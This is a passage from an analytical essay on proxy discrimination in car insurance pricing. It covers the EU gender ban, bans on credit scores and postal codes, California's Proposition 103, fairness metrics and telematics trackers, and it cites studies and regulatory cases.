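The correction suits protected characteristics better than irrelevant ones. A ban on using gender has partly failed if gender's weight moves to another fact, but the driver at 83A gets what he wanted if the letter's weight moves to parking because the insurer has started asking about it. Insurers can evidently ask, since the German insurer that Aseervatham and colleagues studied recorded whether customers had a garage (about 39 per cent had none). Banning an irrelevant criterion may therefore lead an insurer to measure the real cause, or only to use another irrelevant criterion.

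The Dutch House of Representatives has looked into protecting traits such as income, but Van Bekkum told Radboud University that this merely treats the symptoms, because the algorithm will always find other characteristics. He is right that banning one trait doesn't stop the search for others, but "always" is too strong, because a substitute works only to the extent that it correlates with the banned trait. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, a substitute with a correlation of 0.6 restored roughly 30 per cent of the price gap that the ban should have removed.

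### The European ban on gender

Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to base an individual's price on gender. The British government had forecast that women would pay over £900 million a year more for car insurance, according to Pinsent Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*. In its impact assessment, the government expected premiums to rise by up to 25 per cent for younger women and possibly fall by 10 per cent for men.

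Aseervatham and colleagues used about 37,700 German liability policies from 2011 to calculate what insurers could do under the ban on gender-based pricing. Women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 less than men with the same recorded characteristics. Men and women aged 26 to 65 paid roughly the same, and women in their early seventies paid €37 more than comparable men. The researchers then removed gender from the pricing formula, with and without the correction that stops other variables from standing in for it. The two methods gave almost identical prices for most ages, so the other variables did very little to replace gender.

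Young and old drivers were the exceptions, especially young women. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, so engine power can partly substitute for gender. An insurer could strengthen this effect without using any banned criterion by letting engine power change the premium by different amounts at different ages.

The basic model explained 74.8 per cent of the variation in premiums with gender included and 74.2 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that other facts had made up for its removal. But gender had made little difference to most customers' premiums, so removing it could not have reduced accuracy much anyway.

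The evidence from after the ban is fairly weak. Newcastle University (2016) cites a GoCompare study of 7 million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise, of £9. An AA survey in ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* found a rise of about 12 per cent for women aged 17 to 22, while prices for young men hardly moved. Both rises are well below the forecast of 25 per cent, but neither study isolates the ban's effect. A ban on gender mainly moves costs from one group to another, so something else must have caused most of the overall fall.

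Men still get higher quotes. In the first quarter of 2025, customers of the comparison site Confused.com who chose "Mr" received average quotes of £1,695, compared with £720 for "Ms", according to Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*. Age explains some of the gap. On another site, Quotezone, the difference between the same two titles was £313 for 30-year-olds and £100 for 60-year-olds, and at 50 a "Miss" was quoted more than a "Mr". The sites say that insurers do not price by title and that men have, for example, more serious driving convictions.

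This kind of gap could arise because insurers charge drivers with convictions only for the extra risk that convictions predict, which the ban allows, or because they charge more than that, since convictions also indicate that the driver is a man. Average quotes cannot show which explanation is right. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) likewise concluded that final prices could not show whether the ban had worked. It did find that the cost of introducing the ban had faded and that insurers reported no significant continuing costs.

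Montana instead repealed its ban on pricing car insurance by gender. A year later, the Consumer Federation of America's *Montana Auto Insurers Often Charge Women More Since State Repealed Ban* (2022) compared four large insurers. Two charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same, with differences of up to $230 a year. The insurers may have different customers or use gender alongside different facts, but a driver could fairly ask how her gender can indicate both higher and lower risk.

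### Credit scores and postal codes

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts forbid car insurers from using credit information to set rates. *The Credit Score Penalty in Auto Insurance Premiums* (Consumer Federation of America, 2023) recommends that other states do the same, but only with tests to make sure insurers do not replace credit scores with other data that produce the same gaps in premiums.

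Washington State's attempt to ban credit scores in auto insurance pricing shows that such bans can be hard to keep in place. The legislature rejected a ban in 2021, as The Chronicle's *New rule forces Washington residents with good credit to pay more* reported, and the insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, then imposed one by emergency rule. Insurers were not supposed to gain from it, because drivers with excellent credit would lose their discounts and the money would lower other drivers' premiums, according to the Washington Examiner's *Eliminating the use of credit scores for auto insurance*. A county court overturned the rule later that year. Kreidler adopted a permanent version in 2022, but MoneyGeek's *The Credit Score Tax* reports that it also failed in court, because it exceeded his powers. The episode shows that drivers with good credit pay more when a ban begins, but it was too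 short to show which facts insurers would have used instead once they had rebuilt their models.

Chicago has a stricter rule on location, requiring insurers to charge the same price for bodily injury cover in every neighbourhood, which is why Ritov and colleagues left the city out of their test. Such a rule applies whatever data an insurer uses to justify different prices, so insurers cannot replace the postal code with neighbourhood crime or traffic figures. Drivers in neighbourhoods with few claims therefore pay more than they would if prices could vary by neighbourhood.

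Ontario has argued for years about using postal codes to price car insurance. Canadian Underwriter's *IBC’s thoughts on Premier’s mission to end “unfair” postal code rating* reported that Premier Doug Ford called the practice "totally unfair for the people of Brampton, of Scarborough". At the time, an insurer could divide the province into at most 55 territories, with no more than ten in Toronto. A ban would probably raise premiums for drivers elsewhere. *Bill 42 and Ontario Car Insurance*, published by the insurance broker isure, repeats a forecast that premiums in eastern Ontario would rise by 20 to 30 per cent.

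The provincial regulator, FSRA, is changing how insurers use location. Its chief executive, Mark White, declined to ban pricing by location in March 2024 and said "it's not unfair", according to Gambrill (2024). FSRA's *Territories Test and Learn Environment* describes a trial in the Toronto area that lets insurers depart from the old rules on territories for at least two years. By July 2025, FSRA had approved 25 applications from insurers with over 90 per cent of the market but had published no results. Some of the applications add data on weather, traffic and road conditions, and some aim to even out prices between neighbouring areas. Immigration News Canada reports that the provincial government is reviewing postal-code pricing alongside its overhaul of accident benefits.

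Replacing postal codes with traffic data would give a driver in Brampton a better explanation for her premium, but the premium might stay the same. The explanation may satisfy someone who could not see why location matters, but it would not satisfy the member of the public who told FSRA that using postal codes is "not common sense" and that rates should depend on the driving record.

### Lists of permitted criteria

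A legislature can list the criteria insurers may use and forbid all others, instead of banning criteria one at a time. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two American legal scholars, include this among their remedies for proxy discrimination, which they expect to become harder to prevent as AI improves. If the list includes neither letters nor flats, the insurer cannot replace one with the other.

California comes close to this for car insurance. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, premiums must depend mainly on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the customer's driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may add other factors approved by the state's insurance commissioner, but these must count for less. Gender was one of these optional factors until the state removed it, as the campaign group Consumer Watchdog explains.

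Without the ranking, a postal code on the list could determine most of the price. The ranking requires the driving record to matter more, which makes prices easier to defend to customers but can make them less accurate. If location predicts claims better than mileage does, an insurer still has to give mileage more weight, and people in places with few claims pay more than they cost to insure.

Consumer Watchdog describes the three main factors as within a motorist's control. This is only partly true, since a new driver cannot gain ten years' experience by being careful. The factors' relevance is easier to defend, because most people can see how each relates to accidents.

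The evidence is mixed. Ritov and colleagues found that zip codes still affected the quotes they examined in California, and that for most insurers the share of minority residents mattered even after accounting for risk. The system has therefore not settled complaints about location or ethnicity. Predictions about removing gender also differed. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (2019), Schwarcz said he did not expect major changes in premiums, while United Policyholders' *Gender can no longer be used to calculate auto insurance rates* included a forecast that young men would pay less and young women more, with a difference of as much as $500.

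Even with a list, insurers can to some extent combine permitted facts to substitute for excluded ones, as in the German example of age and engine power. A list may also delay improvements. An insurer that wanted to replace a crude measure of location with a question about parking would have to wait for the regulator to approve it.

Someone also has to choose which criteria to permit. *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) collects considerations that affect whether people accept a criterion, including whether customers control it and whether it predicts or causes claims. Another consideration is whether charging for something discourages valuable behaviour, which can be a reason to exclude a criterion even when it is relevant to the risk. For example, some American laws stop insurers from penalising victims of violence by a partner, who might otherwise avoid going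 to a doctor or the police.

### Criteria that the insurer can explain

An insurer could also choose to use only criteria whose relevance it can explain to customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that it would then have to give up some correlations that predict claims.

An insurer may lose very little by dropping a single criterion. A correlation that arose by chance does not help predict next year's claims, and the letter in the parking example removes less than 3 per cent of the subsidy between drivers. The loss from giving up all unexplained criteria at once is harder to estimate, since a hundred weakly predictive facts can together make a good forecast. Rivals that kept using them could also attract the customers who look cheap to insure.

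Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues doubt that insurers can foresee which explanations customers will accept. A rule requiring acceptable explanations, like the "rational explanation" that American regulators ask for, works best against criteria that the insurer cannot explain at all.

Computer scientists have developed many fairness metrics, which are scores for how fairly a system treats people. Most of them compare outcomes between groups. Demographic parity, a common one, cannot help software find irrelevant criteria automatically, because it does not distinguish them from relevant ones. *OptiGrad* (Grari and Detyniecki, 2024) defines it as a prediction that is independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. This is the parity test from the electricity example with no permitted differences, so men and women must have the same chance of each price. The test uses prices and genders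 but not the facts that led to the prices. If men and women equally often have a letter in their address, a surcharge for the letter passes, and it would also pass if the insurer had chosen the addresses by lot. The surcharge would fail if the test instead compared people with and without a letter. But a surcharge for parking on the street, which is a relevant criterion, would also fail a test that compared people with and without a garage.

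A causal measure comes closer to identifying stand-ins, because it estimates what would happen if one fact changed and everything else stayed the same. If the council removed the letter from the driver's address, his price would fall by €40 but his expected cost would not change, so the letter is merely a stand-in. If he moved his car from the street to a garage, and the insurer priced by parking, his price and his expected cost would both fall by €160.

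This measure works only if insurers know what causes accidents, and they rarely do. Applied strictly, it would also exclude accident records, which do not cause later accidents either. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest only that metrics based on causality or control might give some insight, and they doubt that any single metric can capture fairness.

Any such rule also has to cover the final price. Grari and Detyniecki, both of AXA, warn that an insurer can make its cost forecast fair and then undo this when it sets its profit margin. In their experiment, bias against certain groups grew as the insurer tried to turn more quotes into sales. An insurer could similarly drop the letter from its claims forecast, then use it to estimate how much a customer is willing to pay.

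### Monitoring how people drive

Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* describes Drive Like a Girl, a British insurer that started after the European ban. It accepted customers of any gender but required a device in the car to record how they drove. This gave the company a much closer measure of driving behaviour than gender had. HM Treasury reports large-scale growth in such devices since the ban and says they let safer drivers get lower premiums.

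The driving tracker addresses the complaint about irrelevance better than the other remedies do, and Dutch respondents rated it the fairest of all the practices they saw. On average, they rated behaviour-based insurance 0.58 points fairer than data-intensive underwriting, but this advantage came entirely from the car tracker. The step counter scored well below neutral, so monitoring itself does not seem to be why they rated the car tracker as fair.

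The tracker is usually voluntary, but refusing it can become expensive. In the earlier example, 500 careful drivers cost €160 each and 500 careless ones cost €480 each, so at a single price everyone pays €320. Suppose a tracker identifies careful drivers perfectly, and 400 of them accept it while the other 100 refuse because they do not want an insurer to know where they go. If all the careless drivers refuse too, the insurer has to charge the 600 unmonitored customers an average of €427. A careful driver who refuses then pays €267 a year more than one who accepts, and this difference grows with each additional careful driver who accepts.

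Real trackers are less accurate, and some people are freer than others to drive in the way that earns a discount. An insurer may take account of the weather, the light and the time of day, but a nurse on night shifts cannot move her commute to the afternoon. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues add that if every insurer monitored its customers, bad drivers might find no affordable insurance at all. Some people would welcome that, but where the law requires insurance, these drivers could lose their jobs or drive uninsured.

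Monitoring can also bring back seemingly irrelevant criteria, because insurers can pool the data from individual trackers and search them for new correlations. Once an insurer knows where people spend their days, for example, it could find that those who spend them on streets starting with J have more accidents. A rule in favour of monitored behaviour would therefore need to specify which behaviour insurers may use, such as speeding, and prohibit them from using the rest.

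### Calling it unfair and buying it anyway

Someone may say in a survey that insurance based on a step counter is unacceptable and then buy it because it is cheaper. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call this possibility a "fairness paradox", after the privacy paradox, in which people say they value their privacy but do little to protect it. Their survey did not test this, so its ratings don't show how many respondents would pay more to avoid a practice they dislike.

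The Dutch market offers some indirect evidence. The insurer Promovendum advertises its policies as being for people with a higher education, and car insurance for doctors has long existed. Respondents rated the fairness of both kinds of product more than a point below neutral. Insurers can evidently sell products that most people call unfair, though the buyers benefit from these products and may be the minority who approve of them.

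A customer can dislike a practice and still buy the product without contradicting herself. A driver without a letter in her address saves €4 a year with an insurer that charges more for addresses with one. She may think the surcharge on her neighbour is unfair but see no point in paying €4 to protest, since her choice alone would not lower his premium. She could consistently vote for a law banning the surcharge, even if it cost everyone in her position €4. Most customers never learn which criteria an insurer uses, so their purchases are weak evidence of their views on those criteria. To measure how much people will pay for a more relevant criterion, an insurer would have to disclose the criteria behind real quotes and vary the difference in price.
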